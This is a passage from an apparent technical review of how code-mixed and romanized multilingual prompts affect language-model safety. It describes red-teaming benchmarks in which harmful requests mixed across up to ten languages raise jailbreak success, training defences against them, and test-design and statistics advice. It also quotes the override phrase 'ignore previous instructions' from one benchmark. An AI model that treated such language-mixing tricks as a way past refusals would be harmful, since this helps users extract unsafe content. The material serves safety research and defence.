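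A larger gap seems to go with better safety. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap averaged 1.58 in English, where 9% of attacks succeeded, and 0.04 in Bengali, where 55% did.

MPO's training data contained no code-mixed text, but Zhao and colleagues tested MPO on Code-Switching Red-Teaming, a benchmark of harmful requests that combine up to ten languages.

| Model | Attack success before MPO | After MPO |
|---|---|---|
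| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.10% | 1.59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76% | 1.90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.60% | 26.35% |

Refusals learned from separate languages can therefore carry over to mixed requests, but this depends on the training method. None of the nine other methods tried on the same 700 pairs lowered attack success against Gemma 2 on this benchmark, and most raised it slightly.

Requests that mix ten languages are a stress test. Hardly anyone writes that way, so the results may not apply to everyday Hinglish. The scoring counts irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so some of the improvement could come from fewer confused replies. The benchmark contains only harmful requests, so it can't show whether the models also began refusing harmless mixed-language requests. The published safety tests don't include romanized text.

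Papers on later methods report lower attack success than with MPO on requests translated in full. One of these methods, from *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), updates under 1% of a model's parameters.

### Refusals from filled templates

As described earlier, language models often refuse to translate harmful requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) addresses this with MSafeTemp, a pipeline that removes the harmful part of a request before translation.

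1. A language model replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled slots, such as "How do I open [container] without the code?"
2. It translates this harmless template and writes two paraphrases.
3. It fills the slots in the target language with either harmful or benign content. A benign version might ask about the user's own suitcase, and a harmful one about a stranger's.
4. A different language model checks whether each version has the intended meaning and label.

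Some harmful versions also use local groups, events or institutions. The training side of the project expands 2,500 English requests into more than a million prompts in 44 languages. It holds back 500 of the original requests, and every prompt derived from them, for testing.

The researchers trained models on refusals for the harmful prompts and helpful answers for the benign ones, mixed with general instruction data. They then used preference training on pairs of the model's own responses. The table shows results on a separate set of prompts in up to 60 languages.

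| Model and stage | Attack success | Refusals of benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original chat model | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| After training on responses | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| After preference training | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B, original chat model | 21.5% | 2.7% |
| After training on responses | 4.3% | 28.4% |
| After preference training | 2.9% | 19.8% |

The first stage looked almost completely successful except on the benign prompts, where Olmo's refusals rose about tenfold. Preference training reversed only part of the increase in Olmo but most of the increase in Llama. However, Llama's score on school mathematics problems dropped from 84.0 to 68.5 over the two stages. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the general instruction data may be partly responsible.

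The main results cover each language separately and include no tests on mixed or romanized text. To extend the templates to such text, a team could put an English word into a slot in a Hindi template, or romanize the template once and use it for both the harmful and benign versions. The team would still have to check the grammar around each slot, because Hindi words change with the gender and number of nearby nouns.

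### Refusals distilled from the model itself

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the expense of writing refusals in every language by using one model as both teacher and student. The student receives a harmful request, for example in Bengali. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, receives the same request with its English version and an instruction to reason in English and respond in Bengali. The English text helps the teacher recognise the harm, and training moves the student's word-by-word predictions closer to the teacher's.

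Some words in a refusal matter more than others, so the training gives each position a weight:

Weight = teacher's certainty × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred word)

If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives the preferred word a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.72. The weight falls to 0.045 if the student's probability is 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on places where the teacher's certainty is high and the student gives the preferred word a low probability. The researchers also scale the weights to average 1 across each response.

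Qin and colleagues trained models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in ten languages. On MultiJail, the best version reduced Llama 3 8B's average attack success rate from 21.21% to 2.03%. In Swahili, which wasn't in the training data, the rate fell from 69.52% to 4.13%. Qwen3-8B improved much less in Swahili, where one version still had an attack success rate of 63.81%, but only 6.67 points of that came from unsafe replies and the other 57.14 came from invalid ones.

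Showing the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request lowered Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.17 to 18.58. The full method left the score almost unchanged, at 48.16. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned a shortcut from the supplied refusals instead of learning to recognise harm.

The reported tests use complete translations, with no mixed or romanized versions. The method still seems well suited to paired versions of a request, because a team could give the student the romanized version and the teacher the native-script or English one, and nobody would have to write refusals in romanized Hindi. For this to work, the teacher must already reliably refuse the request in the form it sees, and the two versions must mean the same thing.

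### When a script becomes a sign of harm

With all these methods, a model can learn to judge requests by their form instead of their harmfulness if the harmful and harmless training items differ in form. Suppose a team has 600 harmless and 400 harmful requests in Devanagari. It worries about romanized attacks, so it romanizes the 400 harmful requests and adds them to the training set.

| Training items | Harmless | Harmful | Share harmful |
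|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Romanized, harmful items only | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| Romanized, both kinds | 600 | 400 | 40% |

A model trained on only the first two rows can get every romanized item right by refusing all Hindi in Latin letters. It may then refuse someone who asks "Safed kapde se haldi ka daag kaise hataun?", the turmeric stain question from an earlier section. This problem would not show up in a test made up only of harmful romanized requests, because the model would refuse them all and the attack success rate would be 0%.

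Llama Guard 3 is a milder example of how such a result can mislead. In *BanglaShield*'s tests, it flagged 48.2% of unsafe prompts in romanized form, compared with 42.7% in native script, but it also flagged 19.8% of safe romanized prompts, compared with 1.0% in native script. The cause is unknown. The model's training data may have linked unfamiliar spelling with harm, or the model may have misread the text.

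Adding the harmless requests in romanized form, as in the table's last row, makes the share of harmful items equal in both scripts, so the script gives no clue to the label. *BanglaShield* meets this condition because every prompt appears in all three forms, but its Safe prompts are mostly about shopping, so a classifier can still use the subject to guess the label.

Benign twins deal with that problem. A benign twin is a harmless request that closely resembles a harmful one in subject and wording. For example, the twin of a request about opening a neighbour's lock could ask about opening the user's own. The training set should include the twin in every form that the harmful request has.

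| Form | Benign twin |
|---|---|
| English | How do I open my own lock without a key? |
| Devanagari | मैं अपना ताला बिना चाबी के कैसे खोलूँ? |
| Romanized | Main apna taala bina chaabi ke kaise kholun? |
| Romanized and mixed | Main apna lock bina key ke kaise kholun? |

The harmful request differs from its harmless counterpart only in whose lock it is, so a model can't separate the two by script, subject or amount of code-mixing. Both should go through the same converter, because a difference in spelling could reveal the label. Both should also go in the training data or both in the test data.

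People need to check the benign labels too. Safety experts who reviewed a sample of Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts in 11 languages agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones. Some of the supposedly harmless versions still seemed harmful in certain contexts. Training a chat model to answer such prompts could weaken its refusals, and counting its refusals of them as mistakes would make it look too cautious.

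For a chat model, the responses need the same balance as the requests. If every refusal in the training data is in romanized Hindi and every helpful answer is in Devanagari, the model could learn to refuse whenever it replies in Latin letters. Each written form of the language needs both refusals and helpful answers, in the script and style its users expect.

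## How construction changes a measured safety gap

Two teams can start from the same English requests, test the same chatbot and still measure different safety gaps because they made the mixed versions differently. Part of the difference comes from construction artifacts, which are properties that come from how a team made the text and that real users' writing lacks. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, for example, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) made two mixed versions of one set of harmful requests.

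### Ten languages in one prompt

Yoo and colleagues started with the 315 requests in MultiJail, which come in English and in human translations into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They gave GPT-4o the ten versions of each request and asked it for one sentence that switched among all ten languages. The resulting prompts contained 7.83 languages on average. English made up 20.9% of the words, and each of the other languages made up between 7.5% and 10.4%.

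A harmless question in the same style might be "Where 可以 comprare vé الحافلة 내일?" ("Where can I buy a bus ticket tomorrow?"). It takes one word each from English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean.

GPT-4o then judged each response on three measures. Attack success records whether the response is unsafe. Refusal records whether it contains wording such as "I can't help with that", so a response that apologises and then gives harmful details counts as both a refusal and a successful attack. Comprehension records whether the response fits the request. Responses that are off topic or only remark on the languages fail, but plain refusals pass. A model that refuses because of one alarming word, without understanding the rest, therefore gets full credit for comprehension.

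Yoo and colleagues tested ten models. They tested the commercial ones in May and June 2024, about a year before publishing the paper at a conference. All ten are now long out of date, so the rates don't describe current models, but they still show how construction can affect a measurement.

For the six models with full published results, average attack success rose from 14.2% in English to 30.4% on the mixed prompts. That is more than double, which doesn't match the abstract's figure of 46.7% more successful attacks than in English. The abstract's figure may cover all ten models, or it may be a mistaken use of Qwen 1.5 7B's 46.74% attack success rate on the mixed prompts.

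The choice of seeds can also affect the gap. Claude 3 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 1.27% of the English prompts, 13.40% of the Korean and 3.18% of the mixed. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained the model on these requests, since most of MultiJail comes from Anthropic's own data. If so, the English rate is too low, which makes any gap measured from it too large.

### Human and machine translations

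For the second set, GPT-4o received only the English request, translated it into the other nine languages itself, and mixed the results. The table gives attack success rates, with the safety gap in percentage points.

| Model | English | Mixed, from human translations | Mixed, from machine translations | Gap, human | Gap, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.43% | 29.52% | 22.70% | 14.09 | 7.27 |
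| GPT-4o | 13.65% | 26.03% | 23.46% | 12.38 | 9.81 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27% | 3.18% | 3.17% | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.28% | 33.63% | 31.78% | 17.35 | 15.50 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.45% | 46.74% | 41.11% | 26.29 | 20.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.13% | 43.17% | 35.27% | 25.04 | 17.14 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was about half as large on the machine-translated prompts. GPT-4o's gap shrank by about a fifth, but that is only eight prompts out of 315 and could be chance. Five of the six models had clearly or slightly lower rates on the machine-translated set, and Claude's hardly changed. This pattern makes chance less likely overall, although the models all answered the same prompts, so their results aren't independent.

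Yoo and colleagues suppose that machine translation produced formal, direct wording that models could easily recognise as harmful, while the human translations contained slang and jargon that described the harm indirectly. The other two measures, comprehension and refusal, fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo's comprehension rose from 65.40% on the human-translated set to 79.37% on the machine-translated one, and its refusals rose from 52.73% to 60.91%. For GPT-4o, comprehension rose from 67.22% to 87.30% and refusals from 54.18% to 67.34%. However, some of the rise in comprehension may simply reflect the rise in refusals, because refusals count towards the comprehension score.

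The raw rates may also understate how much the two sets differ, because GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to understand more of the human-translated prompts. If every unsafe answer came from a prompt the model had understood, it gave unsafe answers to 45% of the prompts it understood in the human-translated set, 29% in the machine-translated set and 16% in English.

The slang explanation remains a guess. MultiJail's translators were told to preserve the meaning, so any slang in their versions probably came from the English requests, which GPT-4o also saw. The explanation also conflicts with Islam and colleagues' results for casual and formal Bangla, although their scenarios varied along with the style.

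GPT-4o may also have softened some requests while translating them. Its instructions for the second set added a rule that each word be in a different language from the others, so the pattern of mixing may have changed too. The comparison shows that the whole procedure affects the gap, but not how much of the effect comes from translation.

### Whether naturalness matters

Yoo and colleagues argue that concerns about the naturalness and quality of their prompts are "mitigated by the inherent incompleteness of code-switching". This defence is weak because mixed sentences aren't inherently incomplete, and the bilinguals who rated "Will tum come tomorrow?" easily recognised it as something people wouldn't say. The instructions to GPT-4o also defined code-switching as consistent with the syntax of each language, and a sentence built from single words in eight languages can hardly meet that standard.

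The bus ticket question has a CMI of 83, well above the maximum for two languages. It also switches language at all five word boundaries, far more often than the bilingual speakers do in the collections mentioned earlier.

Poor code-mixing can change the request as well as the style. Yoo and colleagues publish six sample prompts with word-by-word translations, and at least two are missing an important part of the original request. In one, a question about how to persuade a married teacher to have an affair became a statement that the teacher is married, followed by a question about how to cheat. Another, about self-harm, leaves out what the writer intends to do. GPT-4o had the English original when it judged the responses, so it may have compared some answers with a request that the tested model never fully received.

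Mixing ten languages also made harmless questions harder for GPT-4o to understand. When Yoo and colleagues mixed general-knowledge questions in the same way, the model's comprehension fell from 98.94% in English to 83.20%, and its accuracy from 89.43% to 70.90%. These questions used a somewhat different set of languages from the harmful prompts, so the results don't show how much of the confusion on those prompts had the same cause.

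Yoo and colleagues also varied the number of languages. They had GPT-4o mix every combination of two, four, six, eight and ten languages, which produced 160,965 prompts, and tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B on them. Attack success rose as the number of languages increased and as more of them had little training data. Even the two-language prompts succeeded more often than single-language ones, and Yoo and colleagues present this as evidence about realistic use.

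That conclusion is too strong, because only 9 of the 45 pairs include English. The other 36 are combinations such as Thai and Swahili, which very few people mix, and the published averages combine them with common pairs such as Chinese and English. Prompts with eight languages are even further from ordinary use, so they work as a stress test but can't be used to estimate the rate for someone who mixes Hindi and English when asking a bank about a loan.

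### Lower success rates in romanized text

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, report the opposite effect. Across 12 models and 12 South Asian languages, success rates fell when the text was in Latin letters.

| Form of the text | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Native script | 0.755 |
| Romanized | 0.416 |
| Lines in native script combined with romanized lines | 0.488 |

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's result depends heavily on how they made the text. They took passages from Wikipedia, turned them into harmless tasks, and added instructions typical of jailbreaks, such as "ignore previous instructions". They then romanized the text with transliteration software from the Aksharantar project. The third form, which they call "mixed", mixes scripts by line rather than inserting English words into Indian-language sentences, so it can't be compared directly with the prompts of Yoo and colleagues.

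"Success" also means something different here. The models had to answer in a fixed JSON format, stating whether they would comply, refuse or abstain. Deciding to comply counted as a successful jailbreak, even though the underlying task was harmless. An answer that broke the format counted as abstaining, so a model that failed to follow the instructions could appear safer.

Requiring the format changed the models' behaviour. Without any jailbreak wording, GPT-4o refused about 65% of harmless tasks when it had to use the format, but none when it could answer freely. The free-answer version of the jailbreak test counted any answer without refusal wording as a success, and every model scored above 0.93. Much of that score reflects willingness to do a harmless task.

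The fall from 0.755 to 0.416 could therefore come from more refusals, more abstentions or more broken answers, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri don't report these separately for each script. Romanization had a similarly ambiguous effect in *BanglaShield*, where harmful compliance fell slightly while responses became less appropriate. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also describe a harmful Odia request that several models answered in native script but often refused in romanized form. This is more direct evidence about safety, but it is a single example.

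The effect varied widely between models. Romanization lowered the success rate by 0.636 for Gemma 2 9B but by only 0.092 for GPT-4o, and made almost no difference to Qwen 1.5 7B or Sarvam 1. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri link the drop to tokenization, the way a model splits text into pieces, but their correlations support this only weakly. The number of pieces per character explains less than 1% of the variation in how much the success rate changed, and the share of Latin letters explains about 10%.

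They acknowledge that their standardised transliteration may miss the irregular spelling of real users. This matters for Urdu, which had the largest fall, from 0.800 to 0.369. People in Pakistan commonly type Urdu in Latin letters and switch between Urdu and English within a sentence. Urdu Wikipedia passages converted to Latin letters by software lack both this irregular spelling and the mixing with English, so the result may not apply to messages that people actually type.

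### Large gaps in two-language text

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, found very large safety gaps with only two languages per prompt. They followed the Matrix Language Frame, using each of ten languages in turn as the matrix language, which provides the grammar, and mixing it with English at a fixed ratio of 60% to 40%.

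| Model | General harms, unmixed | General harms, mixed | Local harms, unmixed | Local harms, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 9.19% | 67.58% | 36.63% | 68.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.84% | 49.08% | 74.79% | 84.08% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.24% | 72.07% | 74.16% | 84.66% |

The general prompts cover harms that most cultures recognise, such as extremism, and the local prompts cover harms specific to one culture, such as caste discrimination. The gaps for general harms were between 21 and 58 points. A large gap evidently does not require ten-language prompts, at least in small models like these.

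The exact size of these gaps is open to doubt. A ratio of 60:40 gives every prompt a CMI of about 40, so the results apply to heavily mixed sentences and not to ones like the loan question, which has a single English word. Banerjee and colleagues describe their baseline as English, so the gap also includes any effect of using Hindi or Arabic at all. In Yoo and colleagues' results, for example, GPT-4o's gap on prompts from human translations was 12.38 points measured from English but only 5.01 points measured from Javanese.

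The mixed and unmixed prompts may also be imperfectly paired. Each published unmixed rate for general harms equals a whole number of responses out of 74, but most of the mixed rates don't, so the two columns seem to cover different numbers of prompts or repeated runs. If the requests differed too, some of the gap could come from them rather than from the mixing.

### The likely direction of each artifact

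The table shows how each artifact probably changes attack success on the constructed prompts. If the English rate does not change, the safety gap moves in the same direction.

| Artifact | Likely effect on attack success | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Broken meaning | Lower if confused answers count as failed attacks, higher if they count as successes | Good evidence that confusion is common; the direction follows from the scoring |
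| Softened wording | Lower if the judge looks for the original harm, higher if any helpful answer counts | Conjecture |
| Leftover English keywords | Probably lower | Conjecture, with one example against it |
| Uniform spelling | Unclear for chatbots; probably makes guard models look better | Demonstrated for language identification, not for safety |
| Implausible mixing | Probably higher | Some evidence from 2024 models |

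**Broken meaning.** Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 English requests, and mixing has no effect on its safety. The conversion garbles 20 of the mixed versions, spread evenly over the set. The chatbot gives confused replies to those 20 and unsafe answers to 8 of the other 80. The measured rate is 8% if confused replies count as failed attacks, a gap of −2 points, and 28% if they count as successes, a gap of 18 points. Yoo and colleagues treat an irrelevant answer as a failed attack, but in the experiments with MPO, irrelevant answers to the same benchmark counted as successes.

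Confused replies also make it hard to predict how a model that understood the prompts better would behave. In the Cohere Labs project, about 4% of the original model's replies were harmful and about 30% were confused. With better understanding, the harmful share would rise to about 34% if every confused reply became a harmful answer, but would stay at about 4% if every one became a refusal. The confused share was higher, at 44% to 45%, in versions that the volunteers had fine-tuned on English data.

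A chatbot is more likely to answer a request with softened wording, but its answer is less likely to contain anything harmful. Softening can therefore raise or lower measured attack success, depending on whether the judge checks for compliance or for harmful content. It could explain part of the lower attack success on Yoo and colleagues' machine-translated prompts, but nobody has counted how many of those prompts GPT-4o softened.

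**Leftover English keywords.** If a generator leaves the revealing words in English more often than bilinguals do, the measured safety gap will probably be too small. However, a word left in English may have less influence when the words around it change. Banerjee and colleagues estimated how much each word influenced Mistral's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a question about damage to historical sites, "deface" stayed in English in the mixed version, but its score fell from 0.79 to 0.28. "Immigrants" also stayed in English and fell from 0.87 to 0.41. Switching a few words can also change a classifier's label in either direction, as it did in *Going PLACES*.

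Uniform spelling probably makes a guard model look better than it is, as it did for the language identifier that Benton and colleagues describe. Its effect on how often attacks on a chatbot succeed is harder to predict. Uniform spelling makes a harmful request easier to understand, which could lead to more refusals, more harmful answers, or both. *IndicJR* can't settle this because it has no human-spelled version for comparison.

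**Implausible mixing.** Yoo and colleagues' tests with two to ten languages are the best evidence that heavier mixing raises attack success. But each added language also reduces the amount of English and makes the sentence harder to read, so implausibility may not be the cause. The effect isn't universal either, since Claude 3 Sonnet gave fewer unsafe answers to the ten-language prompts than to plain Korean ones. In the Cohere Labs volunteers' preliminary test of a single prompt, a model handled romanized Hindi mixed with English fairly smoothly, but adding a Chinese character disrupted how it connected the words. This is very little evidence, but it suggests that unusual combinations of scripts deserve separate attention.

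One dataset can contain several of these artifacts, and they may cancel out. If implausible switches raise attack success by eight points and garbled requests lower it by eight, the measured gap will be the same as with clean text. A newer chatbot that can read the garbled requests might give more harmful answers on the test and appear less safe, even if it handles real users' messages just as the old one did.

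## Designing a test that separates the effect of mixing from artifacts

A team can't tell from a single safety gap whether artifacts have inflated it, shrunk it or cancelled each other out. It can find out by testing each request in one language, in a mixed version written by a native speaker, and in a mixed version generated by software. If a model treats the two mixed versions differently, the way the team made the text has probably affected the result.

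Each request also needs a benign twin, as in training, and a question that checks whether the model understood the request. The table shows the forms of one benign twin. In the matching harmful request, the phone would belong to someone else.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| English | How do I recover deleted photos from my own phone? |
| Mixed, native-written | apne phone ki delete hui photos wapas kaise lau |
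| Mixed, machine-made | Main apne phone se deleted photos kaise recover karun? |
| Comprehension question | Whose phone is it, and what does the writer want to do? |

Earlier studies used only parts of this design. *Going PLACES* compared students' mixed prompts with machine-translated English, while Yoo and colleagues compared two sets that GPT-4o had mixed. Neither had both a native-written and a machine-made mixed version of each request. The native writer should work from the seed prompt without seeing the machine's version, because seeing it would influence the wording.

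### Dividing the gap

If R is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses in each form, then

R(English) − R(machine-made) = [R(English) − R(native-written)] + [R(native-written) − R(machine-made)]

The left side is the total synthetic gap. The first bracket is the natural-form gap, and the second is the construction difference. Suppose a team tests 300 harmful requests.

| Form | Refusals | Rate | Gap from English |
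|---|---|---|---|
| English | 270 | 90% | – |
| Mixed, native-written | 246 | 82% | 8 points |
| Mixed, machine-made | 228 | 76% | 14 points |

The gap is 14 points with machine-made prompts and 8 points with text written by native speakers, so the construction difference is 6 points. A team with only the machine-made prompts would have reported the 14-point gap.

The equation is always true as arithmetic, but this interpretation assumes that the forms match in content, harm and script. If the writers use Latin letters and the generator uses Devanagari, the construction difference includes the effect of the script. It also includes the effect of any excuse a writer adds for the request. Spelling and density of mixing can differ because they are part of what a construction method changes. To measure the effect of density alone, the team can add machine-made versions with the same CMI as the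 native-written ones.

With an English baseline, the natural-form gap also includes the effect of using Hindi. Adding a fourth form, in unmixed romanized Hindi, would separate that effect from the effect of mixing. If the model refused 252 of those versions, or 84%, 6 of the 8 points would appear without any mixing and only 2 would come from mixing.

### Testing whether the difference could be chance

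Both mixed forms contain the same 300 requests, so the team can compare them pair by pair.

| | Machine-made: refused | Machine-made: not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Native-written: refused | 216 | 30 |
| Native-written: not refused | 12 | 42 |

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, in which the two forms had different outcomes. If the form made no difference, the 42 discordant pairs should split about evenly. With b = 30 and c = 12, the version of the test in *BanglaShield* gives

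χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 17² / 42 = 6.88

Subtracting 1 is a correction for small counts, and without it the result would be 7.71. Either figure is well above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. With n = 300 requests, an approximate 95% interval for the construction difference is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

The estimated effect is 6 points, plus or minus 4.2, or about 1.8 to 10.2 points. The construction method probably does matter, but the effect could be small. Treating the two forms as unrelated samples would give an interval of −0.5 to 12.5 points, which includes zero. The number of requests matters too. With 100 requests and the same rates, the discordant pairs would be 10 and 4, and χ² would be only 1.79.

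A team that tests many models and languages will get some significant results by chance. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, machine-translated one part of each harmful request into Chinese or Spanish and left the rest in English. The translated part was either the opening, such as "Write a script", or the harmful task. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 12 requests only when the opening was in Spanish, and 2 only when the task was. The p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the choice of part made no difference, was 0.013. Correcting for the six planned tests raised it to 0.065, above the usual limit of 0.05. The p-value in the hypothetical example is about 0.009, and the same correction could raise it to about 0.05.

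One result, a 13.7-point difference for Mistral Small 4 in Spanish, remained statistically significant after a stricter correction for twelve tests. The tasks were longer than the openings, so the amount of translated text may explain some of the difference. A dataset should therefore record the language of each part of a request.

### When only some requests have native-written versions

Native speakers may have time for only 100 of the 300 requests. The team should choose these at random within each category of harm, before seeing any results, and calculate both gaps on the same 100. If the natural-form gap came from 100 requests and the synthetic gap from all 300, a difference between the gaps could be due to the choice of requests rather than the construction method.

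Suppose the model refuses 90 of the 100 requests in English, 83 in native-written form and 78 in machine-made form. The construction difference is 83 − 78, or 5 points. If the synthetic gap across all 300 requests is 14 points, the estimated natural-form gap for the full set is 14 − 5, or 9 points. This estimate is rough because the construction difference is itself uncertain. If the model refused 10 requests only in native-written form and 5 only in machine-made form, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −2.5 to 12.5 points.

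Automatic checks can also leave an unrepresentative subset. Zhou and colleagues started with 300 harmful requests but analysed only 190, because they dropped a request if any version of it failed a check. This removed all 45 copyright requests and 17 of the 20 about chemical or biological harm. The model that checked whether each prompt kept its meaning often returned no verdict on the chemical and biological prompts. It also rejected 24 copyright prompts that were identical to the originals. People should review whatever an automatic check rejects or skips, and the team should publish the number of requests lost in each category.

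### Keeping versions of a request together

To keep test requests out of training in every form, the team can give each seed prompt a group number and assign the group to training, validation or testing before making any versions of the prompt. The group should include all translations, paraphrases and mixed forms, as well as the benign twin.

*BanglaShield* grouped parallel translations, stylistic variants and duplicate reviews in this way, and kept the romanized and mixed forms with their originals. A random split of its 30,735 texts in the same proportions would have left about 91% of the test texts with another form in the training set.

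Groups also have to include related requests from other datasets. *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* took all its seeds from MultiJail, which *BanglaShield* also draws on, so it wouldn't be a fair test of *BanglaShield*'s classifier. A search for identical text won't find such overlaps between languages, so the team has to trace each request to its source or compare English versions.

### Using several writers, spellings and generators

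A team that uses only one generator can easily mistake that generator's artifacts for a property of Hinglish. The test should therefore include at least two kinds of generator, such as a language model and a word-substitution program, and ideally language models from two families. The team should publish the gap for each generator. If three generators give gaps of 14, 10 and 5 points, an average of about 10 does not show how much the result depends on the method.

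Spelling needs a separate comparison. The team can romanize the same machine-generated sentences twice, once with a converter's single spelling for each word and once with spellings sampled from real messages. Any difference in refusals then comes from the spelling.

Writers should receive requests at random, so that no one person writes all the fraud prompts, and two people should write independent versions of at least some requests. If refusal rates differ by 5 points between two sets of native-written versions, a 6-point difference between people and a generator is not unusual. McNemar's test can't show this, because it accounts for chance in the choice of requests but not in the choice of writers or generator.

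### Confused answers

As the last section showed, a safety gap can change a lot depending on whether confused answers count as safe or unsafe. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instructs its judge to count garbled, irrelevant and wrong-language answers as non-refusals unless they clearly refuse. This is reasonable for counting refusals, but those answers are not necessarily harmful.

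A judge should use separate labels for refusals, harmful answers, harmless but relevant answers, and confused answers. Empty replies should count as missing. Akinode and colleagues recommend reporting the rates of harmful and off-target answers together, because either rate can mislead on its own.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) show in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* that counting every non-harmful answer as a refusal can be misleading. They gave models harmful requests along with web pages that would help fulfil them. When four small models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of 200 non-harmful answers were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model cited language difficulties or failed to give a usable answer. That share falls to 34.5% if vague answers, which may be deliberate, don't count as failures. A language model assigned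 these labels and nobody checked them by hand, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The same problem can make an altered prompt look safer. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory Bangla, models repeated the offensive expression in 95.5% of responses to romanized text. Adding spaces to the text reduced this to 68.7%, but the paper attributes the drop to the spaces disrupting how the models processed the words.

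A comprehension question helps identify such cases. The team should ask it in a separate conversation so that it doesn't affect the response to the request. When Nawal and colleagues asked the small models to summarise harmful requests, the models identified 99.2% of the goals in English but 10.0% to 48.4% in four languages with less training data. With copyright requests excluded, the rate of harmful answers to requests the models understood was about the same in English (67.9%) as in the other languages (71.0%). For requests they didn't understand, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the other languages. Much of the apparent improvement in safety was therefore probably due to confusion.

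Mixing affects comprehension, so if the analysis includes only requests that the model interpreted correctly, these may be simpler than the ones removed. Zhou and colleagues therefore used this restriction only as a secondary check. Gemini recovered both parts of the request from 70.4% of prompts. Keeping only the pairs that it had interpreted correctly changed the Spanish difference from 5.3 points to 4.6 and the Chinese difference from 5.3 points to 6.0.

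Benign twins show whether a model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or more willing to answer everything. Nawal and colleagues found that four commercial models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so the models were less selective in Igbo.

Harmless twins can also show whether a model misunderstands mixed-language requests. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) reports that compliance with harmless spoken requests fell from 70.9% to 55.7% when the speech mixed languages. Off-target answers rose from 4.6% to 16.7%, which accounts for most of the drop.

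### Checking the judge on each form

Judges can also create a gap. Let s be the share of real refusals that a judge recognises and f the share of other answers that it wrongly calls refusals. Then

Measured refusal rate = s × R + f × (1 − R)

where R is the true rate. Suppose R is 90% in both English and mixed form, and f is 2%. If s is 98% for responses to English and 90% for responses to mixed text, the measured rates are 88.4% and 81.2%. The judge alone has produced a gap of about 7 points. With human labels for a sample of responses to each form, the team can estimate s and f and correct the result:

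R = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Many studies lack such labels. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers. Fifteen relied on one family of models for judging, and eight reported no check against human or reference labels. One paper used a judge in five languages but checked it only in English.

Ceccatelli and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's judgments with those of two people on 180 responses. Agreement was 87.8% for single-language speech, 92.2% for English mixed with German or Italian, and 76.7% for German mixed with Italian. The two people also agreed with each other least on the German-Italian responses. Across the whole sample, nearly all their disagreements were about whether an answer was off-target or harmful. Each figure comes from only 45 responses, but the results suggest that a check on one kind of mixing may not apply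 to another.

The sample therefore has to be large enough for each form. In Zhou and colleagues' audit, the main judge matched the human labels on 182 of 185 refusal decisions and 178 of 185 decisions about harmful help. This overall agreement is reassuring, but the audit included only about 20 responses for each of the nine language combinations. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 responses, and the average kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.64.

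In the hypothetical test, bilingual readers should also label both responses in all 42 discordant pairs, because those pairs decide the result. They should label a random sample of the other pairs as well, since the judge may have missed differences there. A second judge from another company is useful but can't replace these readers, because a disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 94 of 311 Swahili responses invalid, while Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 71 of 315 invalid.

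### What to report and release

Gupta and colleagues recommend comparing mixed prompts with matched single-language ones and breaking down the results by switching rate, script and the location of switches. A dataset report should state at least the following:

- **Seeds:** their sources, and the number in each category of harm before and after every filter.
- **Construction:** the generators, versions, instructions and converters, along with the writers' languages, regions and age groups.
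- **Text:** the matrix language, script, spread of CMI with its formula, and number of switch points.
- **Checks:** naturalness ratings, meaning and label errors, and agreement between readers, for each method.
- **Splits:** the grouping rule and any known overlap with other datasets.
- **Judging:** the judge's instructions, its agreement with bilingual readers on each form, and those readers' language skills.
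- **Results:** counts of refusals, harmful answers, harmless but relevant answers, confused answers and empty replies, with the table of paired outcomes and results for the benign twins.

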